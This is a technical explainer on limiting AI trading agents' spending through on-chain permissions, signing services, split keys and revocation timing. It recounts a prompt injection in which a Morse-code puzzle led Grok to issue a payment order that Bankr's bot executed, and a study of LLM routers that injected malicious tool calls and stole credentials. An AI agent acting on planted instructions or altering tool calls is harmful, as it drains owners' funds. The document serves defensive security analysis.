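Many contracts instead use an oracle, a service that supplies outside data such as prices. Alice then has to trust the oracle's operators and the route by which the price reaches her account. L2BEAT's *Exchange risk and how Lighter escapes it* (2026) describes the exchange Lighter, which gets its main price feed from a provider called Stork. As of May 2026, no contract verified Stork's signatures on chain, so users had to trust the feed for everyday liquidations (the forced closing of losing positions) and for the value of their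 open positions if they had to leave through the exchange's emergency exit.

### Lighter, November 2026

Lighter is an exchange that runs on Ethereum and offers perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. Its customers can trade through API keys. In October 2026, Lighter's documentation page *API keys* listed what a key could do without a signature from the customer's wallet: trade, change leverage, move money between accounts with the same owner, and make "secure withdrawals", which go only to the Ethereum address that created the account. Transfers to other owners also required the wallet's signature. It is therefore slightly wrong to describe these keys as able to trade but not withdraw, because a thief with a key could withdraw the money, though only to the owner's address.

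On 16 November, an attacker used a trader's leaked API key to get the trader's money out. According to the exchange's explanation, reported in The Block's *Lighter reopens withdrawals after trader's API key leak* (2026), the attacker moved the money into a public pool, a shared fund opened from the trader's account, in which the attacker already held shares. The pool issued no new shares for this money, so the existing shares rose in value, and the attacker cashed theirs in.

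Lighter presumably treated the trader as the pool's owner, which would have made the transfer a permitted one between accounts with the same owner. Ownership was the wrong thing to check because the harm depended on who held the pool's shares.

Lighter did not disclose the total loss. The Block cites on-chain analysts who estimate it at $15.5 million, while Protos' *Tether-backed Abraxas may have lost $17M in Lighter API leak* gives a higher, unconfirmed figure. A temporary pause on withdrawals let the exchange return about $5 million, though it isn't clear whether the estimates include that money.

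Nothing in these reports suggests that an AI agent was involved. According to Lighter, the trader had used signing software from outside its official development kits, and that software reused values that must be different in every signature. Anyone could then calculate the private key from two public signatures. An AI agent trading on Lighter would hold the same kind of key, and a hijacked agent could have made the same transfer. The documentation already advised customers to give an AI agent a read-only token if it only needs to read their data.

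Lighter now requires a wallet signature for transfers to public pools, and said it was adding permissions for individual keys, including limits on the markets a key can trade. The first change closes the route this attacker took. The second may matter more in the long run, because an attacker whose key can trade in a market with few other participants can still deliberately lose the account's money to a chosen counterparty. This is harder in a busy market, where most orders fill near the going price.

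### Bankr, May 2026

Bankr lets people send and trade tokens by writing to a bot, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and it did so for Grok, xAI's chatbot.

On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 and reconstructs the events from posts on X. Someone had asked Grok to decode a Morse code message. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, which was a payment instruction addressed to Bankr's bot, and the bot carried it out. A membership token in the wallet had reportedly given the wallet wider transfer rights beforehand. The original message has been deleted, so some details remain uncertain.

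Bankr's team blamed a prompt injection (planted instructions) for getting Grok to order the transfer, according to a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The team added that Bankr holds no keys to the wallet and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Evidently, Bankr's bot could still get a transfer signed. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also attributes the loss to how the AI interpreted its input, not to a flaw in a smart contract.

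The instruction appeared to come from the right account. The bot had no way to detect that Grok was answering a stranger's puzzle, or that nobody with authority over the wallet had decided to pay anyone.

The Bankr developer who posts as 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the bot ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but that a rewrite of the software left the block out. Bankr has since added a stronger one. The developer also said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. The new block covers only one account, though, and any other chatbot that has a wallet and answers strangers in public could cause the same problem.

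A spending limit can work even if the trick goes unrecognised. In August 2026, Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* listed default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The DRB transfer was worth at least 310 times either limit. However, a dollar limit on a token like DRB again needs a reference price, and if that price is too low, the limit lets too many tokens through. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped the transfer whatever the reference price, but Bankr leaves that control off by default.

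### Checking the result

An account can check a call's effect rather than its form. The code records Alice's balances, makes the call and compares the balances afterwards. If she has lost more than 500 USDC or gained too little ether, the code reverts everything. This works whichever function the agent called and however many other calls were nested inside it. It also catches an order that fails without an error. Consensys Diligence (2024), in an audit of MetaMask's contracts for delegated permissions, warned that a transaction there could succeed without the intended action taking place.

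The same audit found two medium-severity weaknesses in a rule on minimum token balances. Its lock was insufficient, and payments needed a separate address. Balance checks are prone to such weaknesses because a balance is only a total. If two trades are open at once and each must bring in 0.2 ether, a single payment of 0.2 ether can satisfy both checks unless the code keeps the trades separate.

A balance check also misses harm that hasn't reached the balance yet. If the agent gives a thief a token allowance, Alice's balances stay the same until the thief uses it, in a later transaction that doesn't run her account's code. The check doesn't cover money held inside an exchange either, so even a perfect one on the Lighter trader's Ethereum wallet would have made no difference.

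A minimum-return condition is simpler, because most swap functions already have a field for one. But an agent that fills in the field itself can enter zero, and a number that Alice fixes at the start goes out of date. For example, if ether costs 2,000 USDC, she might demand at least 0.24 ether for every 500 USDC, which is 4% below the market rate. If ether then falls to 1,000 USDC, the agent can accept 0.24 ether when the market would give 0.5, and she loses 260 USDC per swap. If ether instead rises to 2,500 USDC, the market gives only 0.2 and every swap fails. For a permission that lasts 30 days, the account therefore has to calculate the minimum from a current reference price, which carries all the risks described above.

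Even a perfectly set minimum return can't test whether Alice should be trading at all. If a planted message convinces her agent that ether is about to double, the agent can buy at the market price every day and pass this check each time.

### Simulating the transaction first

A wallet or signing service can simulate a transaction before signing it, much as a bundler does before accepting an operation. The simulation lists the transaction's effects, including new allowances, which a balance check would miss. In the Bankr case, a simulation would have shown 3 billion DRB being sent to an unknown address.

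But a simulation only forecasts the result, and other transactions can change the price before the swap executes, so a swap that looked fair may no longer be fair. Alice therefore still needs a condition in the transaction itself to hold the result to the forecast. Someone also has to decide whether the forecast is acceptable. If the agent decides, it will approve a transfer it has been deceived into making. If Alice decides, she has to approve every swap, which the agent's permission was meant to spare her.

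### Stating a goal and letting others carry it out

The agent can also let someone else choose the route for a trade. In an intent-based system, a user signs a statement of the result they want, such as "at least 0.24 ether for 500 USDC by noon", and third parties called solvers compete to deliver it. A contract releases the USDC only if the ether arrives. Alqithami names Anoma as one such design and proposes a Transaction Intent Schema, a standard format for stating goals unambiguously so that different systems can read them.

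The agent no longer chooses contracts or assembles calls, so it can't pick a malicious contract or put an argument in the wrong place. Competition between solvers may also bring a better price than the order's minimum, but if only one solver responds, it has little reason to offer more.

Although it is called an "intent", the signed statement records only what the agent ordered, which may be very different from what Alice wanted. For example, Protos reports, from unconfirmed accounts, that the Lighter attacker used CoW Swap, a trading service that works through solvers, to turn the stolen USDC into ether. The orders were clear, but a solver would not have been able to tell from them that the money was stolen.

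### Recording why an action was allowed

Alqithami also proposes a Policy Decision Record, which would let outsiders verify how a system applied its policy to an action. Antoine describes a related draft, ERC-8165, which records each operation on the chain with its step number, whether it succeeded and the plan it is claimed to belong to. At present, the chain shows what a session key was permitted to do but not what the owner wanted it to do.

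A record can help somebody stop losses sooner, though it can't block a transaction itself. If Alice reads it every evening, she sees on the first day that 500 USDC went out and nothing of value came back. If she can stop the agent before its next swap, she loses 500 USDC instead of 15,000. A record that included the policy version might also have shown Bankr that its block on Grok's replies had disappeared.

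A record can't establish that the reason for an action was a good one. A record of the Bankr transfer would have shown a valid instruction from the account that controlled the wallet. The agent's explanation is no more reliable than the agent, and a full log of its reasoning would mostly help to reconstruct the mistake afterwards.

### Can a rule capture what the owner wants?

Fortune's *Crypto wallets keep getting robbed due to a basic design flaw* (2026) argues for limiting the damage. It proposes keeping savings in a vault and giving the wallet only what one session needs, namely a spending limit, permitted destinations and a time window. At worst, the user then loses what they were about to spend. This approach doesn't require a theory of what the user wants, and it works equally well against a model's mistakes and theft. However, the amount at risk can still be large, as it is for Alice,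 who was about to spend three quarters of her account.

Antoine agrees that today's permissions only limit the damage, but he considers this an unsolved problem and thinks prevention is years away. A session key can't express conditions such as "only if the pool has enough liquidity" or "only if the previous step succeeded".

Several of his examples are weaker than they look. In the first, an agent keeps to its $100 limit but sends the money through a contract outside its permitted list, and every check passes. An account that enforced the list would refuse that call, unless a permitted contract made it on the agent's behalf. In another, a deceived agent sends the proceeds of a swap to an attacker. A condition on the recipient would prevent this. Common session-key formats have no field for the liquidity or the success of an earlier step, but a smart contract can look up or store these facts.

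So rules can match a purpose more closely than he acknowledges, at least when the owner can state it in terms of on-chain data. But each further condition adds code that may have bugs, often relies on a data source that somebody can manipulate, and makes the account refuse more good trades.

His argument is much stronger for facts outside the chain. A contract cannot detect whether Grok was relaying a decision or solving a puzzle. The essay suggests that cryptographic proofs of a model's computation might eventually help, though they require far too much computation today. Such a proof would show that a given model produced a given output from a given input. A proof for the Bankr transfer would have been valid, because Grok did write that reply.

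Another difficulty will remain even with better technology. People use an AI agent instead of a fixed script largely because they can't write down in advance what it should do in every situation. Alice's task is easy to specify. She wants ether at a fair price, and a handful of conditions reduce the possible loss from 15,000 USDC to 150, as long as the reference price is sound. If she had asked the agent to "grow the account" on any exchange it liked, she could hardly have written a condition that separates a bad investment from a bold one, and the spending limit would have been almost her only protection.

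## Limits enforced when a transaction is signed

An owner can also enforce limits before a transaction reaches the account's code, by keeping the key away from the agent. The agent then asks a separate service to sign each transaction, and the service first checks that the transaction is within the limits.

This is useful because a model can repeat anything it can read, including a private key. In February 2026, an AI agent called Owockibot accidentally published its own key, which led to a loss of about $2,100. Instructing a model to keep the key secret lowers this risk but can't remove it.

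An ordinary Ethereum account can't replace its original key, so if that key leaks, the owner can only try to move the money to a new account before somebody else takes it. *Who Swept My ETH?* found that 4,081 (97%) of a list of 4,189 addresses with leaked keys had been pointed to malicious contract code. On one account whose key was public, several attackers kept replacing each other's code to catch the next deposit.

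### From request to signature

The signing company Turnkey (2025) has published a detailed description of its system. If Alice's agent used such a service for a swap of 400 USDC, the request would go through these steps:

1. The agent prepares the unsigned transaction, adds the time and signs the whole request with an API key. This key identifies the agent to the service but has no power on the blockchain.
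2. The service looks for the matching public key in Alice's records. It rejects the request if the key is unknown, or if the timestamp is too old or in the future. The time check stops anyone from capturing a request and sending it again much later.
3. A parser extracts the details of the transaction, and a policy engine compares them with Alice's policies. The answer is "deny" unless a policy explicitly allows the request, and one policy that denies it overrides any number that allow it.
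4. If the answer is "allow", the signer signs the transaction with the wallet's private key.
5. The service or the agent's own software broadcasts the transaction. Circle, the company that issues USDC, warns users of its signing service that the reply to a request doesn't mean the transaction is final.

Turnkey runs the policy engine and the signer in secure enclaves, parts of a processor built to keep code and keys hidden even from the machine's operator.

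The agent could still reveal its API key. But a thief with that key could only request what Alice's policies allow, and Alice could delete the key from the service's records without sending a blockchain transaction. Those records also need protection, because a dishonest database administrator could restore an old copy in which the deleted key still works. Turnkey prevents this by regularly re-signing the records with the current time and rejecting copies whose signature is too old.

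Turnkey's policies don't apply to the root quorum, a group of users that at first consists only of the user who set up the account. If the agent has that user's credentials, it can bypass its limits. Turnkey recommends a larger quorum later on, for example two out of three people. A policy can also require both the agent and a human to approve a transaction.

### Splitting the key

A service that stores a whole private key is an attractive target for attackers. Threshold signing splits the key among separate machines, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign.

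The idea behind a 2-of-3 scheme is that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. Choose a random slope, say 5, and define f(x) = 7 + 5x. The three machines receive the shares f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 and f(3) = 22. Any two shares give the key, for example 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A single share reveals nothing, because a line through one point can have any starting value. (Real schemes use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime.)

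The machines could send their shares to one place and rebuild the key for each signature, but the key would then be exposed at that moment, as the wallet maker Zelcore points out. In threshold signing, they combine partial signatures instead. In a simple signature scheme, the signer calculates

s = r + c · k

where k is the key, r is a random number used only once and c depends on the transaction. Since k = 2 · f(1) − f(2), the first machine can calculate r₁ + 2c · f(1) and the second r₂ − c · f(2). The sum is a valid s, with r = r₁ + r₂, and neither machine has revealed its share. Real protocols add safeguards against machines that cheat. Ethereum's usual signature scheme also needs more exchanges between the machines, because it involves dividing by a secret number.

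The machines can create their shares jointly, so the whole key never exists. The wallet provider Dynamic describes this method in its documentation.

Alice could give one share to each of two signing companies and keep the third offline. Her agent would have none. The two companies would check and sign each swap together. If one went out of business, Alice could move the money using her share and the other company's.

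Splitting the key between two companies enforces a limit only if each company checks the transaction for itself. If the second company signs whatever the first one sends, a thief who controls the first can get anything signed. Circle offers a separate check to developers who control their users' wallets. The developer hosts one of two machines, and that machine signs only after the developer's own software has approved the transaction.

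Security also depends on who runs the machines. If each of three machines independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. But if one company runs all three with the same software and administrators, a single breach can expose every share, and the chance may be close to 1%.

Circle's agent wallets need both shares of a split key to sign a transaction, and Circle hosts both machines that hold them. Circle states that it can't move the money without the user's involvement. This may well be true, but users have to rely on Circle's internal controls, because no other organisation has to approve a transaction. In *The Custody Illusion*, the essayist suisuss accepts that the cryptography of split keys is sound but argues that some companies using it have only an illusion of security.

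With a network of independent operators, no single company can sign alone or waive the limits. But every signature has to wait for several operators, and a new policy has to reach all of them. Lit Protocol, which sells signing with programmable policies, gives speed as a reason for checking policies in an enclave instead of waiting for "slow consensus on every decision". The company is promoting its own design, but the delay does matter for an agent that trades often.

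### Circle's agent wallets

An agent uses a Circle wallet through a command-line program and never receives the key shares. According to Circle, the owner can cap how much USDC and EURC (a euro-pegged token) the wallet moves per transaction, per day, per week and per month. Alice could set these caps to 500, 500, 3,500 and 15,000 USDC. If she sets none, the default is 100 USDC a month, so her agent couldn't complete a single 400 USDC swap. This default is much safer than the empty fields in Starknet Agentic's policy, which permit everything.

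The owner can also list permitted or forbidden addresses, separately for each chain. Contract lists apply to the contracts the agent calls. Recipient lists apply to the recipients of transfers and to the addresses that may receive an allowance in USDC or EURC.

Alice needs both kinds of list. To swap USDC, her agent must first call the USDC contract to give the exchange an allowance. If she permits that contract without restricting recipients, the agent can also give an allowance to a thief, who can then spend it in a transaction that Circle never checks.

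The caps count an allowance in full when the agent requests it, and don't count the swap that later uses it. If this works exactly as Circle describes, the agent can exceed the daily cap. It can set an allowance of 500 USDC on Monday without using it. On Tuesday it can swap that 500, set a new allowance and swap another 500, so 1,000 USDC leaves in one day. The caps also don't count the ether the agent has bought, which could be worth 5,000 USDC after ten days.

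All these policies work only on main networks, so Alice can't try out her limits on a test network, where a mistake would cost nothing. She could instead start with a wallet that holds a few dollars and check that Circle refuses transactions that break her limits.

To change a policy, the owner has to enter a code that Circle emails them. Circle warns owners not to give an agent unrestricted access to their inbox, because anyone who can read the code can log in and change the limits. Coinbase, whose agent wallet also uses emailed login codes, is more relaxed and notes that an agent with inbox access can read the code directly. However, Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions for agents, tells the agent to run the command that changes the limits and ask the owner for the code. The owner should therefore check which limits the agent has entered before giving it the code.

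### MetaMask's agent wallet

MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a wallet whose key stays in an enclave on a server. The service may simulate a transaction, scan it for known threats and compare it with the owner's policies. If something looks wrong, it holds the transaction until the owner approves or rejects it by phone or email.

MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a standard setting, Guard Mode, in which the owner can limit the networks, addresses and token recipients, as well as the total value that leaves the wallet in any 24 hours. Beast Mode drops all of these limits and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky.

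The daily limit is in dollars, so the service has to estimate what each transaction is worth. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* explains that swapping 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for DAI, another dollar token, counts as $20. This is stricter than Alice's rule and would limit the losses from repeated round trips. But the service adds a transaction to the total only once it has been submitted. If it doesn't also reserve the amount beforehand, two simultaneous requests could each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

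MetaMask says the total can also be wrong if a transaction doesn't go through its servers or can't be simulated. The total also leaves out signed messages, such as those for Permit2, a contract that lets the holder of a signed message take tokens without a separate transaction from the owner. A signing service that limits transactions but not messages can therefore leave a way around its cap.

### Requests altered before they reach the signer

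A signing service can apply its policies correctly and still sign a transaction that the model never requested. Many agents reach their models through a router, which forwards requests to several model providers. The router can read everything that passes through it and change the model's instructions before the agent's software carries them out.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into the model's tool calls, the instructions that an agent's software executes. Seventeen used Amazon cloud login details that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took ether from a wallet the researchers owned.

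*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes how the researchers connected a coding agent to each router and carried out every returned instruction in an isolated environment. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the agent could act without asking for approval and was working on a Rust or Go programming project. Short tests can easily miss such routers, so the count of nine is a minimum for this sample. The 2% rate doesn't carry over to all routers, because the sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities and left out routers built for large companies.

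The stolen ether was worth less than $50, and the theft didn't involve an altered payment. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the private key had passed through the router in readable form. A signing service would have prevented this theft because the agent would have had no private key to send.

The nine routers that changed instructions are a harder problem for a signer. Suppose Alice's model orders a swap of 400 USDC and one of these routers changes the order. The new order has a valid format, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent can't tell it from the provider's real response. The agent's software then signs the altered request with its genuine API key. Because the signature covers the whole request, the signer could detect a later change, but it can't detect one the router made before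 signing.

| Change by the router | Does the signer refuse? |
|---|---|
| 400 USDC becomes 4,000 | Yes, because of the cap |
| The exchange becomes another contract | Yes, if the policy names the exchange |
| The buyer of the ether becomes a thief's address | Only if the policy checks the recipient inside the swap |
| Ether becomes a nearly worthless token | Only if the policy checks the token or price |
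| 400 USDC becomes 500 | No |
| The model decides not to trade, but the router adds an order | No, if the order is within the limits |

Agents can avoid this risk by connecting directly to the model provider. Crosley reports that, for agents that need a router, the researchers want providers to sign their responses so that the agent's software can detect changes. The researchers knew of no major provider that did so. Xie and colleagues instead built a router that forwards messages inside an enclave. The agent's software verifies the enclave before sending anything. The router blocked all the types of attack from the April study and added about 6 milliseconds per request. Both solutions assume that the model's original instruction was sound, so neither helps if a planted message has deceived the model.

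### Choosing between a signer and a contract

| | Limits at the signer | Limits in the account's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bypass them? | Anyone with the whole key or enough shares, or with the power to override the policies | Anyone with the master key or the right to change the code, or who finds a bug |
| Can outsiders verify them? | Only in part, with the provider's help | Yes, if the contract's source code is public |
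| How fast can the owner change them? | As soon as the service accepts the change | After a transaction is included, plus any time lock |
| How many chains do they cover? | Every chain the service supports | One chain per deployed account |
| What if the service is down? | The agent can't get new signatures | The limits keep working as long as the chain does |

The best argument for a signer is that it can check a transaction against information a contract doesn't have, such as a list of known scams, before anyone pays a fee. A signer also works on chains without smart accounts, and a company can add a financial guarantee. MetaMask, for example, covers losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions it has judged safe.

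One policy for many chains is convenient, but the owner should check how it counts spending across them. Circle applies a global limit on every supported Ethereum-compatible main network, but its description does not make clear whether all chains share one total. If each chain had a separate total, an agent with a limit of 500 USDC a day could spend 5,000 USDC a day across ten chains.

The best argument for enforcing limits in a contract is that no company can waive them, and anyone can inspect the code in advance. Signing companies can offer some of this transparency through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. Cubist's *Introducing programmable key management policies* describes attestations that a customer can share with outsiders to prove which policy code guards a key. But an attestation can't prove that nobody has another copy of the key.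 In MetaMask's agent wallet, for example, some owners can export the recovery phrase, and anyone who has it can sign without going through the service.

Owners can combine limits enforced at signing with limits enforced on the blockchain. Surf's *Signing Flow and MPC Overview* describes a system that requires three of five key shares for every signature and also ties permissions to a vault on the blockchain. Alice could do something similar by giving the signing service her session key and keeping the master key herself. A thief who broke into the service could then swap only 500 USDC a day on the named exchange. If the service went down, her agent would stop trading, but she could still move her money with the master key.

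## How long revocation takes on one chain

Alice can withdraw her agent's permission early by revoking its session key. After she clicks "revoke" in her wallet, her account keeps accepting the agent's orders until a block includes the revocation. Her exposure is the most she can lose between when the agent goes wrong and when its permission stops working.

### The parts of the delay

The delay starts when the agent goes wrong, which may be long before Alice finds out. She has to notice the problem, decide what to do and sign the revocation, and then the network has to include it in a block. If noticing takes 25 minutes, deciding 10, signing 4 and inclusion 1, the delay is 40 minutes. The block becomes final later, but the account enforces the revocation as soon as it is included, so the wait for finality normally adds nothing to her exposure.

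As a formula:

D = noticing + deciding + signing + inclusion

exposure = min(B, S(D))

B is the account's balance, and S(D) is the most the scope lets the agent spend in a period of length D. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the agent gets nothing of value for the money and hasn't touched its allowance beforehand. For Alice's 20,000 USDC and a delay of 40 minutes, the results are:

| Limit in the scope | Most the scope allows | Exposure |
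|---|---|---|
| 500 a day, rolling 24 hours | 500 USDC | 500 USDC |
| 500 a day, steady refill | about 514 USDC | about 514 USDC |
| 500 a day, reset at midnight | 1,000 USDC | 1,000 USDC |
| 500 per transaction, no daily limit | 600,000 USDC | 20,000 USDC |
| No limit | Any amount | 20,000 USDC |

The third row applies if midnight falls within the 40 minutes. In the fourth row, the agent sends one transaction every two seconds, so it could send 1,200 in 40 minutes. It empties the account with the first 40, which take about 80 seconds.

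Cutting the delay to 20 minutes would barely change this table. Without a daily limit, the money is gone long before a person can react. With a rolling limit, the agent can take 500 USDC at once and then has to wait, so Alice's deadline is 24 hours after the first bad swap, when another 500 USDC becomes available.

Each minute of delay matters more for an agent that makes many small payments. Suppose an agent pays 1 USDC per request for data, makes a request every two seconds, and has no daily spending limit. It can spend 30 USDC a minute, so a 40-minute delay in revocation costs up to 1,200 USDC.

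### Noticing, deciding and signing

Noticing a problem can easily take longer than any other step. An owner who reads the agent's record every evening may notice it almost 24 hours late. A program that watches the account can compare each swap with the market price and send an alert within seconds of the swap's inclusion in a block, though the alert doesn't help much if Alice is asleep.

In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a different alarm, which compares an agent's behaviour with a baseline. It is part of a framework for identifying agents and tying them to responsible owners. In their example, a trading agent's response time has a mean of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, and the alarm goes off when a response time differs from the mean by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. If the agent then takes 280 milliseconds,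 its owner gets an alert that somebody may have swapped the underlying model.

This alarm would probably be slow. The example uses the 95th percentile of response times over 30 days. If a new model answers more slowly, that figure hardly moves until the slow answers make up 5% of all answers in the period, which takes a day and a half at a steady rate of requests. The researchers acknowledge that shortening the period speeds up detection but causes false alarms. A planted message also might not change the response time, because the same model is still running.

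Alice can decide more quickly if the key is easy to restore. A false alarm then means a few missed swaps, so she can revoke first and investigate afterwards.

Signing is slow if the master key is in a safe across town. On Solana, the approval itself also has to be quick, because a transaction normally contains the hash of a recent block and expires after about 150 blocks. Diachuk (2026), in *Solana Alpenglow is live*, points out that shorter blocks have cut this period from about 60 seconds to 30. If Alice takes longer than that to approve a revocation on her hardware wallet, she has to start again. (Solana's "durable nonces" avoid this expiry, but she has to set one up beforehand.)

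An Ethereum transaction doesn't expire in this way, so Alice could sign a revocation in advance and keep it ready. Its nonce, fee limit and gas limit still have to be right on the day she needs it. The gas limit could become too low after Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, which CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date* puts in late January or early February 2027. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) says the upgrade will sharply raise the gas cost of creating new state, meaning new entries in the chain's records. If Alice's revocation adds a new "revoked" entry, one signed before the upgrade could run out of gas and fail. Deleting the key's existing entry avoids the problem because it creates no new state.

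### Inclusion and finality on four chains

| Chain | New block | Finality |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | Every 12 seconds | 13 to 19 minutes |
| Arbitrum One (rollup) | About every 0.25 seconds | Ethereum's 13 to 19 minutes, plus the wait until the sequencer posts the data |
| Base (rollup) | Every 2 seconds, with previews every 0.2 seconds | As for Arbitrum One |
| Solana | Every 0.2 seconds | About 0.15 seconds (target) |

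The Ethereum finality figure comes from the Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule*. Neither that figure nor the block time is likely to fall soon, because the research group Ethlabs has shelved its proposal to shorten blocks from 12 seconds to 10. The block times for the two rollups date from 2025.

Solana has changed most. It finished halving its block time on 9 October 2026 and replaced its consensus protocol on 21 October. The Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) compares the new target of 150 milliseconds with 12.8 seconds under the old protocol. Diachuk calculates that the shorter blocks alone had already cut the old figure to about 6.4 seconds, so the new protocol accounts for somewhat less of the improvement than the usual comparison suggests. The 150 milliseconds are counted from when there is a block to vote on, so they exclude the time a revocation takes to reach a block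 producer. Chainstack's *solana alpenglow consensus* adds that nodes without a stake may learn of finality about one block later.

Which of these chains Alice uses makes little difference to her delay. If inclusion took one second instead of a minute, the delay would fall from 40 minutes to about 39.

After a user revokes an agent's permission, finality matters to her only if the network replaces the block that contains the revocation. The new block could then place one of the agent's swaps before the revocation, even though the account had refused that swap in the old block.

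The network rarely drops a block in favour of another. ethPandaOps' *Fast Confirmation Rule on Mainnet* (2026) counted 1,900 of these orphaned blocks in 131 days, or about one in every 500 slots. Most of them were never likely to be kept. Half got votes from 0.4% or less of the validators assigned to the slot, and none got votes from more than 47.8%.

The fast confirmation rule can give an owner more certainty than inclusion does in about 13 seconds, rather than a quarter of an hour. It confirms a block by counting the votes for it, and node software can run it without a change to the protocol. The rule assumes that messages between honest validators arrive by the end of the slot and that at least 75% of the stake is honest. Using a simplified version, ethPandaOps estimated that the rule would have promptly confirmed 96.9% of slots and none of the 1,900 orphaned blocks. On the worst day,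 when an upgrade disrupted the network, the share of slots it would have confirmed promptly fell to 80.4%. Developers were still adding the rule to node software during 2026. The Nimbus client had a release with it by April, according to *Fast Confirmation Rule (FCR) #6, April 14, 2026* (2026), while the Teku client's developers were still working on it in July.

### A race between two transactions

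If a revocation and a swap are both pending, whether the swap succeeds depends on which executes first, even within the same block. If the revocation is the tenth transaction in the block and the swap is the eleventh, the swap fails. One revocation also stops every pending swap that would execute after it, so Alice doesn't have to cancel them one by one.

On Ethereum, a thief who has stolen the session key can watch the public mempool for Alice's revocation and, when it appears, send a swap with a higher fee to get ahead of it. Whoever builds the block chooses the order of transactions, which doesn't strictly follow fees. Crypto Valley Journal's *Ethereum Glamsterdam upgrade* reports that specialised builders outside the protocol produce more than 88% of Ethereum's blocks and arrange the transactions for profit. This profit is usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV (Alqithami).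 A builder with no ties to the thief can therefore put his swap first because it is worth more to the builder than the revocation.

The scope determines the fee the thief can profitably offer. If he can still take 500 USDC, a fee of 600 would lose him money. With 20,000 USDC unprotected, he could offer thousands and still profit, and Alice would have to outbid him. If the agent has already used up its rolling allowance, he gains nothing by winning the race.

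Alice can avoid giving a warning by sending the revocation privately to block builders, but then only those builders can include it. Suppose her service reaches builders who produce half of all blocks, in random order. The average wait is two slots, or 24 seconds, and the chance that the revocation is still waiting after five slots is 1 in 32. For most owners, half a minute of extra delay is better than a public warning. For the same reason, Alice shouldn't tell the agent beforehand.

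On the other chains, a thief can see fewer pending transactions. Solana has no public mempool like Ethereum's, and senders forward transactions towards the next scheduled block producer. On Arbitrum One and Base, pending transactions normally go straight to the sequencer. Fees can still affect the order in which transactions execute. Diachuk warns against claims that Solana's faster finality ends front-running, since the new protocol doesn't determine that order.

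ERC-4337 adds a complication of its own. Even if Alice's revocation has its own nonce queue, it may have to wait for the next bundle when one of the agent's swaps already has the account's place in this one. To avoid this, the account's code can accept a revocation as an ordinary transaction from one fixed address that Alice controls, without a bundler. (Whether other people should have this power too is a separate question.)

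### A compulsory wait for large actions

An owner can also make the agent's transaction wait so that the revocation takes effect first. Ramil and colleagues propose a "challenge window", in which every action above a certain size must wait Δ blocks after submission before it can execute. They require Δ to be larger than λ, the longest time a transaction normally takes to become final.

In the paper's example, a trading agent may trade up to $50,000, and any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes λ = 20 blocks to become final. The agent submits a $50,000 trade at block b₁. Five blocks later, the owner submits a revocation, which becomes final at b₁ + 25. The trade can't execute before b₁ + 64, so the contract blocks it because the permission has already been revoked.

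The example works, but the proof goes too far. Let t₀ be the time of the agent's submission and t the time of the revocation. The revocation becomes final by t + λ, and this has to happen before the action can execute:

t + λ < t₀ + Δ

A revocation takes λ blocks to become final, so the owner has to send it before t₀ + Δ − λ. The proof instead covers any revocation sent up to t₀ + Δ and wrongly derives the inequality from Δ > λ. If Δ = 64 and λ = 20, a revocation sent at the end of the window, t₀ + 64, becomes final at t₀ + 84, 20 blocks too late.

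With the researchers' numbers, the owner has 64 − 20 = 44 blocks, or 8.8 minutes, to revoke. They nearly acknowledge this limit when they concede that a revocation at b₁ + 50 might come too late, although their proof would cover it. Their stated result is correct but much weaker, because it covers only revocations submitted before the challenge window opens. An owner would want the window mainly so that she can react after seeing a suspicious trade.

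The example's λ of 20 blocks is also too low for Ethereum, even though the example uses Ethereum's block time of 12 seconds. Twenty blocks take 4 minutes, while finality takes 13 to 19 minutes, or about 65 to 95 blocks. The 64-block window is shorter than even the fastest finality, so the condition Δ > λ fails and the result guarantees nothing. If finality takes 19 minutes, the window would have to be 95 + 44 = 139 blocks, or about 28 minutes, to give the owner her 44 blocks.

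In practice, the challenge window gives the owner more time than this suggests. A contract on Ethereum reads the current state, including transactions that aren't final yet, so the revocation only has to be included before the trade executes, as long as the network doesn't replace the block. If inclusion takes up to a minute, or five blocks, the owner has 59 of the 64 blocks, or 11.8 minutes, to send the revocation.

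Another gap in the proof is harder to close. The proof assumes that every revocation becomes final within λ, and bases this on the assumption that honest nodes agree on a single history. But honest nodes can agree on a history that omits the revocation, and the attacker in the paper's model can delay network messages and produce blocks. The proof therefore also needs a guarantee that the network includes a valid revocation within a known time.

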